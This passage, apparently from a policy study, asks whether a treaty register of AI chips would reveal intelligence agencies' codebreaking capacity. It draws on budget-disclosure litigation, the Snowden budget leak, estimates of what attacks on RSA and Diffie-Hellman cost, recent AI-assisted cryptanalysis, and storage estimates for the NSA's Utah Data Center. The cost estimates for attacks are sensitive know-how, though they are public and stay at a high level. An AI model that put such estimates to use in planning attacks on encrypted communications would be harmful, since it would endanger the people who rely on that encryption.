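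The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, had existed for 31 years when the Pentagon acknowledged it in September 1992. Newspapers had been naming it since the early 1970s. Opponents of the announcement expected it to create pressure for more disclosures, and it did. In 1994 senators complained publicly that the NRO had built a headquarters in Virginia for more than $300 million, using a contractor's name as cover, without properly informing Congress. This caused a political scandal for the office, but nobody has shown that an adversary learned how to defeat a satellite from the disclosures.

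These two cases are weak evidence about the effects of disclosing a secret, because Moscow already knew of both the satellites and the agency. They are better evidence about the effects of official confirmation. The CIA argued in *Zubaydah* that confirmation can do damage even when the press has already reported a fact, but no such damage has come to light in these cases.

### The budget total in court

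The total intelligence budget is the closest parallel to a national total of computing capacity. Predictions about the effects of disclosing it were unusually specific, and there is a long record to check them against.

For decades the government hid intelligence spending inside other parts of the federal budget, mostly the Pentagon's. In 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the House Appropriations Committee accidentally published figures for national and military intelligence and for the CIA. Two years later John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, testified that President Clinton believed disclosing the yearly total would not in itself harm intelligence activities. Clinton said he was authorising its release, but FAS still had to sue to get the number, according to Mother Jones (1999).

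George Tenet, Deutch's successor, released total intelligence budgets of $26.6 billion for 1997 and $26.7 billion for 1998. He later explained in a sworn statement, *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (2003), that the budget had grown by less than 0.4 percent between the two years, so an adversary was unlikely to be able to connect the increase with a particular programme. Tenet said that only the total would be released, and that figures for individual agencies and programmes would stay secret.

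In 1999 Tenet refused to continue disclosing the intelligence budget. Steven Aftergood of FAS had sued for that year's budget request, and Tenet told the court that releasing it could do harm in three ways. Foreign governments could use the number to link spending to particular programmes. They would learn how America assessed its strengths and weaknesses, since an increase suggests that officials thought existing efforts inadequate. They could also stop trying to estimate the number and direct their spies at something else.

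Tenet also argued that disclosing an official total could help an analyst find where the money was hidden. The analyst could add up the lines in the published federal budget that seemed to contain secret money, compare the sum with the official total, and repeat the check each year.

The logic is sound in an idealised case. Suppose an analyst suspects 40 budget lines, each of which is either wholly secret intelligence money or none of it, giving 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible combinations. If the totals range up to $30 billion and the government rounds them to the nearest $0.1 billion, a published total can take about 300 values. If the combinations' sums were spread evenly across those values, one total would leave around 4 billion combinations. If the amounts in the lines also changed independently each year, a second total would cut that to about 12 million, and after five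 totals probably only the right combination would remain.

An analyst learns much less from real budgets. Most lines change little from one year to the next, so each new total rules out far fewer combinations. A line may also mix secret and ordinary spending, and officials can move the secret part. Still, the calculation shows why Tenet could accept disclosing two totals and object to a third.

Judge Thomas Hogan ruled for the CIA in November 1999. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* holds that a third consecutive figure would give adversaries "too much trend information". Hogan did not find that releasing the first two had done any damage. He said the law did not require the CIA to prove harm, only to predict it with reasonable specificity and without contradicting evidence. Clinton's view did not help Aftergood because the president had never ordered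 the release of the 1999 figure.

FAS (1999) replied that the two earlier releases had not damaged national security. It had no access to the two secret statements that Hogan had read, so it could not rule out hidden harm. But Tenet's 2003 public declaration, which discusses both releases at length, mentions no harm from them.

That declaration came from a second lawsuit by Aftergood, over the 2002 total. Tenet now predicted "serious damage" and added that, after the attacks of September 2001, hostile governments might pass their findings on to terrorists. He compared the total to the border of a jigsaw puzzle, which makes the other pieces easier to place. One of those pieces was his statement to Congress that counterterrorism made up nearly 10 percent of the CIA's budget request. This was a weak example, because a total for all agencies would not have revealed the CIA's budget, which an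 adversary would have needed to convert the percentage into dollars.

In a brief, the CIA argued that Tenet had "a panoramic view of all the relevant information" and that Aftergood did not. The CIA won again. Aftergood won once, in another case in April 2005, when a court ordered the agency to disclose its 1963 budget. *Court Orders CIA to Disclose 1963 Budget to FOIA Advocate* (Pacifici, 2005) noted that it was the first order of its kind.

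### Two decades of published totals

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended publishing both the overall intelligence budget and the budgets of individual agencies. Congress settled the argument over the overall figure in 2007 by requiring its publication, but it did not adopt the recommendation on agency budgets. Within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, the Director of National Intelligence must publish the amount Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program. The president can waive this requirement for a year by telling Congress that publication would damage national security.

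ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a page kept by the director's office, has a national figure for every year from 2006 to 2025. It also gives the Military Intelligence Program, which supports operations by the armed forces. The amounts for selected years, in billions of dollars, are:

| Fiscal year | National | Military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 80.1 |
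| 2013 | 49.0 | 18.6 | 67.6 |
| 2016 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 70.7 |
| 2019 | 60.2 | 21.5 | 81.7 |
| 2022 | 65.7 | 24.1 | 89.8 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |

Adversaries therefore have 20 consecutive national totals, although Hogan thought three would be too many. The annual changes have been far larger than the 0.4 percent change that reassured Tenet in 1998. The national budget rose by about 9 percent in 2008 and again in 2023, and fell by about 9 percent in 2013, when automatic spending cuts took effect.

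The government also discloses more than the original law required. Since 2011, under another act of Congress, it has published the amount it requests for the national programme. The Pentagon has disclosed the military total for every year since 2007, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires it to. It released the latest figure, $30.9 billion for 2026, on 30 October 2026. The department said that the release did not jeopardise any classified activity, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

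The department made the same finding about its request for 2027, which is $50.0 billion according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. That is nearly 50% more than the $33.6 billion it requested for 2026. On Tenet's reasoning, a foreign analyst should be able to use such a jump to look for a large new programme, but officials who know what the money is for published the figure anyway. The national request stayed at $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

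No official has publicly identified any harm from these totals. The military figures are the more persuasive evidence, because the department published them voluntarily and could have stopped if it had seen serious damage. Opponents of openness often warn that one disclosure will lead to others, and this partly came true when disclosure of one total led to disclosure of several more. But officials have kept to Tenet's refusal to disclose figures for individual agencies and programmes. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) repeats that the office will release nothing classified beyond the total.

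### The detailed budget that leaked in 2013

Edward Snowden's leak of the 2013 intelligence budget gave the *Washington Post* each agency's budget, with separate amounts for types of work and details of the workforce. About $11 billion and 35,000 staff went to the Consolidated Cryptologic Program, which pays for signals intelligence and codebreaking at the NSA and in the armed services. The document also listed about $2.6 billion for covert action and $387 million for collecting intelligence from public sources, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

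The leak showed how the agencies divided a request of $52.6 billion, a total that was already public. About a fifth was for cryptologic work. That share showed that the United States put great effort into intercepting and breaking messages, which a foreign government would have assumed. The press had also estimated the NSA's budget closely before the leak. Neither the cryptologic share nor the NSA's budget identified a message, a cipher or a target.

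James Clapper wrote in the introduction to the document that the agencies were investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" to defeat adversaries' encryption and exploit internet traffic. His statement suggested that the NSA had found, or expected to find, a way to break encryption that other people trusted.

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, doubted it. He argued in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* that the mathematics would remain the most secure part of any encryption system, and that software bugs, bad passwords and companies secretly helping the NSA were more likely weaknesses. Clapper's sentence could not settle the matter because it named no cipher, but it gave researchers a question to pursue. A 2015 study of Diffie-Hellman, a common way for two computers to agree on a secret key, drew on leaked documents to propose an answer.

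The detail was therefore more informative than the total, and the description of the work was more informative than its cost. The *Post* seems to have made a similar judgment. It published summary tables and charts but withheld about 90 percent of the document because, its reporters wrote, sensitive details were "so pervasive". The public record does not show what Russia or China learned from those tables, and any official assessment of the damage remains secret.

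Another story from Snowden's documents had a visible effect. In October 2013 the *Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their own data centers. Yahoo announced the next month that it would encrypt its links, and Google sped up encryption work it had already begun. The companies knew what to fix because the story identified the exposed connection, whereas the disclosure that cryptologic work cost $11 billion revealed no weakness that anyone could fix.

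The leaked tables are a closer match for a compute treaty than the published total, because the register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would break down chips by site, much as the leaked document broke down money by agency. States would also update the register every quarter rather than once a year, so Tenet's argument about trends applies more strongly to the register than to the budget.

### How much weight the cases can bear

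There are only about a dozen cases, and they are not a random sample. People remember 1927 and 1948 because the losses were severe, while histories mostly omit leaks that changed nothing. Disclosures of totals are skewed toward harmless outcomes instead. Governments usually released totals after deciding they were safe, as Tenet did in 1998, so the lack of harm may partly reflect good judgment about what to release.

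Harm from publishing a budget total would also be much harder to detect. When a country changes its cipher, codebreakers eventually notice that they can no longer read it. If China used American budget figures to move some money into protecting its communications, Americans might never see the connection. The Room 40 study could show Germany's reaction only because the Allies had captured German files, and no such source exists for Beijing today. American agencies may know of damage that they keep classified. The lack of known harm from the published totals is therefore good evidence against the "serious damage" Tenet predicted, but poor evidence against small or gradual losses.

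A sudden change in a total can also be revealing. According to McKay, GC&CS had 125 staff in 1939 and almost 9,000 by January 1945. If Germany had learned of that growth during the war, it would have had good reason to suspect that Britain was breaking an important cipher, though the number would not have shown which one. A tenfold rise in the chips at a known NSA site might prompt the same suspicion in Beijing.

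## Calculations of what computing capacity reveals about codebreaking

Learning how many people worked at Bletchley Park could only have made a foreign government suspicious, but learning how many chips an agency owns lets it estimate which of its own messages are at risk. Mathematicians have published how much computation the best known attacks on most common ciphers require, and the government can divide that amount by the number of chips. For most ciphers in use today, the estimate is the same whether the agency has a thousand accelerators or a million.

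The estimate starts from the key, the secret number a cipher uses to scramble and unscramble a message. A key of n bits can take 2<sup>n</sup> values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

### Trying every key

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and the receiver use the same key. DES, the old American standard, had 56-bit keys. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits. If a cipher has no mathematical flaw, an eavesdropper can only try one key after another, and on average will find the right one after trying half of them.

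Suppose a register shows that the NSA has 100,000 accelerators, and that each can test 10 billion keys a second. Together they test 10<sup>15</sup> keys a second. There are about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible 56-bit keys, so the cluster needs 72 seconds to try them all and finds the right one in 36 seconds on average. With a 128-bit key, the average search takes about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> years, or roughly 400,000 times the age of the universe.

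The testing rate is an assumption, and the true rate varies with the cipher and the chip. But if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the length of key the agency can search changes by only about three bits. Doubling the number of chips lets the agency search keys only one bit longer in the same time, and using a thousand times as many adds only ten bits.

The declared total therefore doesn't help anyone judge whether an agency can break DES or AES. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a declaration starting at 16 accelerators, which would find a DES key in under three days on average. To find a 128-bit AES key in a year, an agency would need about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> accelerators. At 700 watts each, they would use about two million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

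The size of the cluster matters for keys of roughly 65 to 80 bits. The NSA's hypothetical cluster would take about 19 years on average to break an 80-bit key, and a cluster ten times larger would take about two years. A government that still relied on an 80-bit cipher would want to know which cluster it faced, but it could also avoid the problem by switching to AES, which is free and runs on almost any computer.

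### Factoring large numbers

Symmetric ciphers do not give two people who have never met a way to agree on a key. Most internet connections have long used public-key methods for this, the oldest of which are RSA and Diffie-Hellman. An RSA public key contains a very large number that its owner made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key.

Factoring is much faster than trying every possible prime, so RSA keys have to be far longer than symmetric ones. For numbers of this size, the fastest published method on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues give its running time in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), their study of Diffie-Hellman:

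exp[(1.923 + o(1)) × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>]

Here N is the number to factor, ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. If we ignore the correction, the exponent is about 56.7 for an 896-bit number, 60.1 for 1024 bits and 81.0 for 2048 bits. The increase of 3.4 from 896 to 1024 bits makes the number about 30 times harder to factor, and the increase of 20.9 from 1024 to 2048 bits makes it about a billion times harder.

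The formula is better at comparing the computing needed for two similar lengths than at estimating the computing needed for either, because the correction can hide large multipliers. It does well on short steps. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020, expected the 862-bit RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing. The formula gives 2.6. For the longer step from 1024 to 2048 bits, the estimate of a billionfold increase could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but no agency could buy enough chips to close a gap even a hundredth that size.

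### The 2015 study of Diffie-Hellman

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, two computers agree on a large prime p and a smaller number g, both public. One computer picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of g<sup>a</sup> after division by p. The other picks b and sends the remainder of g<sup>b</sup>. Each then combines its own secret with the number it received to get the remainder of g<sup>ab</sup>, their shared secret. An eavesdropper who wants the shared secret has to work out a or b from one of the transmitted numbers, a problem called the discrete logarithm.

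A version of the number field sieve solves this problem too. Nearly all of its work depends only on the prime. An attacker who does that work once for a given prime then needs little more computation to break each connection that uses it.

Adrian and colleagues tried this on 512-bit primes. American export rules of the 1990s had limited some software to that length, and many web servers still accepted it in 2015. Preparation for each of two primes took a week and about ten core-years, the work one processor core does in ten years. Part of it ran in the idle time of 2,000 to 3,000 cores. The team then solved 3,500 cases, with a median time of 90 seconds each. Of the vulnerable sites, 82% used the same prime, which came with the Apache web server software. The week of preparation for that prime would have let the team attack connections to about 7% of the million most popular secure websites.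 Microsoft, Mozilla and Google responded by making their browsers refuse primes shorter than 1024 bits.

The team then estimated the cost for longer primes:

| Length of prime | Preparation | Each connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits (measured) | 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
| 768 bits (estimated) | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days |
| 1024 bits (estimated) | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |

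The team extrapolated the computation needed to prepare for a 1024-bit prime from its estimate for 768 bits, using the running-time formula to scale that estimate up by a factor of 1,220. Titan, then the most powerful supercomputer in the United States, would have needed 117 years for the most demanding stage, so finishing that stage in one year would have required about $11 billion worth of such machines. Earlier research on factoring suggested that custom chips could cut the cost by a factor of 80. On the optimistic assumption that the same saving applied here, a machine costing hundreds of millions of dollars could prepare for one 1024-bit prime a year.

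Few single targets would justify such an expense, but a small number of primes protected much of the internet. Standards writers had published recommended primes in 1998, and software makers built them in. According to the team's slides of October 2015, preparing for one common 1024-bit prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 66% of VPN servers and 26% of SSH servers. VPNs are encrypted links that companies and governments use to connect their offices, and administrators use SSH to control computers remotely. Preparing for a second prime would have exposed connections to 18% of the top million secure websites.

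The team thought the NSA might already have done this. The agency's budget was large enough for such a machine, and the version leaked in 2013 showed increases of about $100 million in each of two codebreaking programmes. Other leaked documents, published by *Der Spiegel*, described an NSA system that decrypted VPN traffic without interfering with it. The system needed both sides of the opening exchange between the two computers, and usually a password-like key shared in advance. It sent this material to high-performance computers and held the encrypted traffic for up to 15 minutes while it waited for the result. An attack on Diffie-Hellman would need the same inputs. Spyware planted on a VPN device would need fewer, so the team considered it a poorer fit with the documents.

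Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that this did not settle the matter, because the documents do not describe the mathematical technique and the NSA also used spyware. One leaked figure, the system's target of 100,000 keys an hour, fits their theory less well than the rest. At 30 core-days per key, meeting that target would occupy 72 million processor cores around the clock, about 240 times as many as Titan had. Custom chips and more preparation could greatly reduce this number, and solving one exchange can yield several keys, but the study does not show that these savings would be enough.

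The size of the NSA's computers contributed little to the inference that the agency was reading VPN traffic. The budget showed that the agency could pay for an attack, and surveys of the internet showed that an attack would be worth paying for. Only the documents about the workflow suggested that the NSA was actually reading the traffic. A register of computing clusters would have supported only the claim that the agency could afford an attack.

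### The keys that depend on cluster size in 2026

In September 2026 the public factoring record was broken twice in 16 days. The previous record, RSA-250, had taken roughly 2,700 core-years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude, the company's AI model, and published both primes (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026).

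Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the family of chips that includes AI accelerators. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out at an average of some 1,100 GPUs. Weis used idle machines and did not speed up the sieve. According to a Japanese summary, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), he concluded that many organisations with data-center GPUs can now break 1024-bit RSA keys, while 2048-bit keys remain safe from this approach.

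This run measures the computing needed for factoring in the same unit that a compute register would use. If factoring a 896-bit number takes 30 GPU-years, the formula gives about 900 GPU-years for a 1024-bit number. The table uses that figure and the key-testing rate assumed earlier to show what clusters of different sizes could do. It assumes that the agency's chips match those Weis used and that the work divides perfectly among them. Some of the work does not divide perfectly, so the larger clusters would do somewhat worse than the table shows.

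| Accelerators | Longest symmetric key searched in full in a year | Longest RSA key factored in a year | Time to factor one 1024-bit RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 bits | about 1,030 bits | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 71 bits | about 1,120 bits | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 74 bits | about 1,220 bits | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 78 bits | about 1,320 bits | 8 hours |

Hardly anyone uses RSA keys between 1,030 and 1,320 bits long. Common lengths jump from 1024 to 2048 bits, and even a 1536-bit key is about 100,000 times harder to factor than a 1024-bit one, so a million accelerators would need some 90 years to factor it. A Chinese official would conclude from any of the four totals in the table that the 1024-bit keys should be replaced and the 2048-bit ones kept.

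An agency's declared computing total shows how many old RSA keys it could break. Each key must be factored separately, so 5,000 accelerators could factor five or six 1024-bit keys a year, and 100,000 could factor about 110. A government that still uses thousands of such keys would learn from the total whether the NSA has to choose its targets carefully.

The size of the cluster matters more for breaking Diffie-Hellman with a common 1024-bit prime, because one long job exposes many connections. Adrian and colleagues estimated that this job would take about 40 times as much work as factoring an RSA key of the same length, which would now mean 36,000 GPU-years. They probably overestimated the work. In 2015 they expected a discrete logarithm shorter than 795 bits to take 36,500 core-years, but in 2019 another team solved a 795-bit one and factored an RSA number of the same length in about 4,000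 core-years in total. If we scale down the work for RSA-250 with the formula, factoring accounts for about a quarter of that total. The discrete logarithm then took only about three times as much work as factoring, which suggests 2,700 GPU-years for a 1024-bit prime.

With those two figures as limits, 1,000 accelerators would need between 3 and 36 years to prepare for the prime. A cluster of 10,000 would need between three months and four years, and 100,000 between ten days and four months. Suppose a foreign ministry connects its embassies with old VPN devices that use such a prime. If the NSA declares 1,000 accelerators, the ministry might leave the devices in place for a few more years. If the NSA declares 100,000, the ministry should assume that the NSA can read the traffic. The ministry would then replace the devices, and the NSA would lose a source of intelligence.

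This is a loss, and the agencies' argument is strongest here. But the ministry could have protected itself without any register, since Adrian and colleagues publicly recommended moving to primes of 2048 bits or more in 2015. The governments most likely to learn something from the total are those that ignored this advice for eleven years. Such governments exist, and an agency has good reason to value them as targets, but officials who ignored the cryptographers would probably not study a table of chip counts.

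Any such calculation also contains large errors. *New RSA number factored*, a post about Lu's record, equates the strength of an 862-bit RSA key with that of a 74-bit symmetric key. Scaling down from the September run, we can estimate that factoring an 862-bit number would take about 12 GPU-years. A full search of 74-bit keys would take about 60,000 GPU-years at 10 billion keys a second per chip. A rival who relied on the usual conversions between key lengths could therefore misjudge an agency's codebreaking capacity by a factor of thousands, even with an exact count of its chips.

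### How better methods change the calculation

All these figures assume that the agency uses the best published method. If it has a better one, a rival who divides the computation required by the published method by the number of chips will get the wrong answer, even if the chip count is accurate.

Attack methods improved slightly throughout the autumn of 2026. In September researchers forged signatures for 1024-bit RSA keys without factoring the keys, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*. The technique also lowered the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. In November AI agents at Google DeepMind found ways to reduce the computation needed to forge signatures and to factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, though keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).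 The estimate of 900 GPU-years for a 1024-bit key is therefore already somewhat too high.

A larger advance came in July, against HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The researchers reported that the work cost roughly $100,000, about the price of three H100s.

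The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. To get the same gain from hardware alone, an agency with 100,000 accelerators would need nearly seven trillion. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme, so the discovery exposed no messages. The result is still reliable. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack on the weaker version runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers keys.

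Anthropic also reported an attack on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher that scrambles each block of data in 24 rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge a cipher's safety margin. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed about 2<sup>86</sup> steps. If each step took as long as testing one key, the cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 2,400 years. The new attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The example shows that a better method can shorten an attack by far more than any plausible purchase of chips could, though nobody has extended this one to the full cipher.

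Gains on AES, the most heavily studied cipher, were much smaller. The same model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack remains wholly impractical, and AES as people use it has at least ten rounds. A rival who uses AES therefore probably has less to fear from secret methods than one who uses a national cipher that few outsiders have examined.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. They do not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and gave no methods. Both plan to move their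 own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

An outsider cannot redo the earlier calculations with these methods, because nobody has published what the methods attack or how much computing they need. The US government can, because the companies promptly told it. The NSA may therefore already know of attacks that a Chinese analyst could not work out from a complete list of the agency's chips. The analyst would underestimate what the NSA can break, because a total that looked too small to threaten some cipher might be more than enough.

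The announcement also offers a recent example of what makes people change their ciphers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA called on 2 December for a faster move to the new standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and that eight large technology companies backed the call. These companies own some of the world's largest clusters, and much was already public about their size. News that a better method existed prompted the hurry. The same news gives foreign governments a strong reason to replace old public-key systems, whatever they later learn through a treaty about the NSA's hardware.

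### Custom chips and sudden growth

An agency could accept all of this and still object that its purchases might reveal a secret method, for example if it ordered chips of an unusual design or suddenly needed far more chips.

The objection is sound for custom chips. Adrian and colleagues estimated that one stage of the work on a 1024-bit prime would take 3 million custom chips running for a year, at about $2 per chip plus $2 million for the design. Such chips could do little else, so a rival who saw them listed in a declaration would know that the agency was attacking RSA or Diffie-Hellman. A description of their circuits could also reveal the length of the numbers they handle, just as the pattern lengths in Colossus matched the wheels of the Lorenz machine. If the circuits suited no published method, the description would also give foreign mathematicians a valuable clue to the agency's secret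 method.

An AI treaty does not need this information, because a register limited to AI accelerators would leave such chips out. Designs may still leak, as those of one American codebreaking machine did, but declaring accelerators would not add to that risk. The agency's interest in hiding its custom machines is therefore a reason to define "AI chip" carefully, but it does not justify hiding Nvidia accelerators housed nearby.

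Sudden growth is harder to dismiss, because it would show up in the number of ordinary accelerators. Suppose the NSA owns 5,000 of them and secretly finds a method that cuts the computation needed to break 2048-bit RSA by a factor of 100 million. Breaking one key would then take roughly 10,000 GPU-years, or about two years on the existing cluster. The agency would have good reason to buy 45,000 more chips and cut the time to between two and three months. A register updated every quarter would show the expansion, and the Chinese government might guess the reason.

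Growth reveals this much only if the new method reduces the computation by a factor within a fairly narrow range. Below a factor of about 20 million, even 50,000 accelerators could not factor one key in a year, while above about 200 million, the original 5,000 would be enough. The agency might still expand then to break more keys, but it could do so slowly. The attack on the smallest version of HAWK took hours to run, so an agency that had found it in secret would not have needed a new hall.

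A rival also has to consider the other reasons an agency might buy accelerators. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the NSA has a new codebreaking method at 5%, and thinks an agency with one would expand its computing tenfold in 60% of cases. If an agency without one would do so in only 3% of cases, seeing the expansion should raise Beijing's estimate to about 51%. The 3% figure might have been realistic when codebreakers were among the few customers for so much computing power, but in 2026 an agency may well want tens of thousands of accelerators to transcribe and translate speech. If agencies without a new method would expand in 30% of cases, the same expansion should raise the estimate only to about 10%.

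These percentages are invented, but they show which details an agency should guard most closely. The general demand for AI hides the purpose of an expansion as long as the register lists only chips. The purpose would be much easier to infer if the NSA also had to declare its workloads, or if its purchases closely followed some event that Beijing knew about. Reporting once a year instead of every quarter would make the purchase dates less precise, but it would also make the treaty somewhat less effective at detecting new clusters in time.

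## The Utah Data Center: estimates from floor space and measurements from water bills

The calculations so far used invented clusters, because no agency publishes its chip counts. The NSA's Utah Data Center provides a real test case. The government disclosed the center's floor area and power supply before construction began, and outsiders used those figures to estimate how much data it could store. In 2014 a newspaper obtained the center's water bills, over the NSA's objection that they would reveal its computing power.

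The center stands on Camp Williams, a military base in Bluffdale, about 25 miles south of Salt Lake City. The NSA named the location when it announced a contract for the utilities. In *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates* (2009), an unclassified request for funds, the agency described a first phase with 30 megawatts of "technical load", the power that reaches the computers. The wiring and cooling could later support 65 megawatts. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, found the dimensions on a website for prospective contractors: 100,000 square feet of raised floor for the machines and 900,000 for support and administration. The machines occupy four halls of 25,000 square feet each.

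Published costs for the data center range from $1.2 billion to $2 billion. Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) gives the lowest figure, which is the value of the construction contract. The Associated Press gave $1.7 billion. *Utah Data Center* (Bamford, 2012), a *Wired* article by a writer of several books about the NSA, gives $2 billion.

The contents of the halls are secret. NSA officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) only that they had planned the capacity with Moore's law in mind, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every year or two. An intelligence official told Bamford that the center would be critical for breaking codes as well as for storing intercepts. The budget request is consistent with this account because it includes enough power per square foot to run high-performance computers.

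### Storage estimates from three exabytes to a yottabyte

Estimates of the center's storage ranged from under three exabytes to a yottabyte. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes and a yottabyte is a million exabytes, so the highest estimate was more than 300,000 times the lowest.

Bamford cited a 2007 Pentagon report about expanding a worldwide military network to handle yottabytes of data, then worked out how many pages of text the Utah center would hold if the NSA ever filled it with a yottabyte. The number did not come from any calculation about the building, but other journalists repeated it as an estimate of the center's capacity. NPR reported five zettabytes, or 5,000 exabytes, according to Reason's *NSA May Be Spending a Mint on a Data Storage Facility*.

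The power supply rules out both figures. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, estimated in 2013 that disks and their servers needed about 4.2 megawatts per exabyte. *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a post on the signals-intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, applied this rate to the site. The first phase's 30 megawatts would support about 7 exabytes of storage, and the full 65 megawatts about 15. A yottabyte would have needed 4.2 million megawatts, well above the average output of all the world's power stations at the time.

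Kahle also estimated the building's storage capacity from its floor space after *Forbes* showed him blueprints. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Blueprints reveal NSA's Utah mega storage center is not quite so mega* reports that he allowed 10 square feet for each rack of equipment, which gave 10,000 racks. At 1.2 petabytes per rack (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte), the halls would hold 12 exabytes.

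Lux Ex Umbra estimated that each rack needed 25 to 30 square feet, including aisles, so only 3,300 to 4,000 would fit. But the densest racks on sale held 2.5 petabytes each, giving a total of 8 to 10 exabytes. The two estimates differed by a factor of about three in the number of racks and two in the capacity of each, and these differences largely cancelled out.

Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, expected the center to hold less than three exabytes. The blog Lux Ex Umbra objected that the center would then use more than 10 megawatts per exabyte, which seemed implausibly wasteful for a new building. It settled on 7 to 10 exabytes of disk, or perhaps 15 to 20 if the NSA also used tape, which takes about a quarter of the space.

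The estimates based on the building's limits fell within a factor of about seven of each other. The huge estimates came from writers who considered what the Pentagon might someday want to store. On DSHR's Blog (2013), the storage engineer David Rosenthal considered how much data there was to collect. A year of American phone calls would fill less than a third of an exabyte, so recording every call would not require a yottabyte.

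Even the careful estimates assume that storage fills the halls, but floor space and power together give a hint about whether it does. At Kahle's rate, a rack of 2.5 petabytes draws about 10 kilowatts, so 3,300 to 4,000 racks would draw roughly 35 to 42 megawatts. The NSA planned for 65 megawatts. The difference might be a safety margin, but it is also consistent with some racks holding machines that use more power than disks. An analyst would need both figures to draw this inference, which makes it a small example of the mosaic argument.

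One of the NSA's own figures helps show how long the center could store data. Lux Ex Umbra cites an agency document that put the internet data the NSA was processing at about 29 petabytes a day, or 10.6 exabytes a year. The agency reportedly deleted most of this after three days. A center with 7 to 10 exabytes of storage could keep between eight and eleven months of it. From this capacity, a foreign government could reasonably conclude that the NSA would have access to its old messages for much longer than three days. But the U.S. government had itself published the building's dimensions and the daily data volume.

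### The fight over the water records

*Salt Lake Tribune* reporter Nate Carlisle asked for local records about the center in May 2013. A few months later he received files with the water figures removed, according to TheBlaze's *Why the NSA tried to keep its water use a secret* (2014). In November the newspaper revealed that Bluffdale had agreed to sell the NSA water at a discount. The agency paid $2.05 per thousand gallons, while other large customers typically paid $3.25, according to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered To Disclose How Much Water It Uses*.

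In December Carlisle asked for the water records under Utah's public records law, and Bluffdale refused. The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) reports that the city cited a state exemption for records whose release would endanger government property or programmes, along with the NSA's unwillingness to release them. Carlisle appealed to the State Records Committee, which heard such disputes.

David Sherman, the NSA's associate director for policy and records, had explained the agency's objection in an undated letter to Bluffdale. He wrote that anyone who computed the rate of water use could determine the center's "computing power and capabilities", and from these deduce "how much intelligence NSA is collecting and maintaining". Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014) quotes the passage, which contains no calculations to support either inference.

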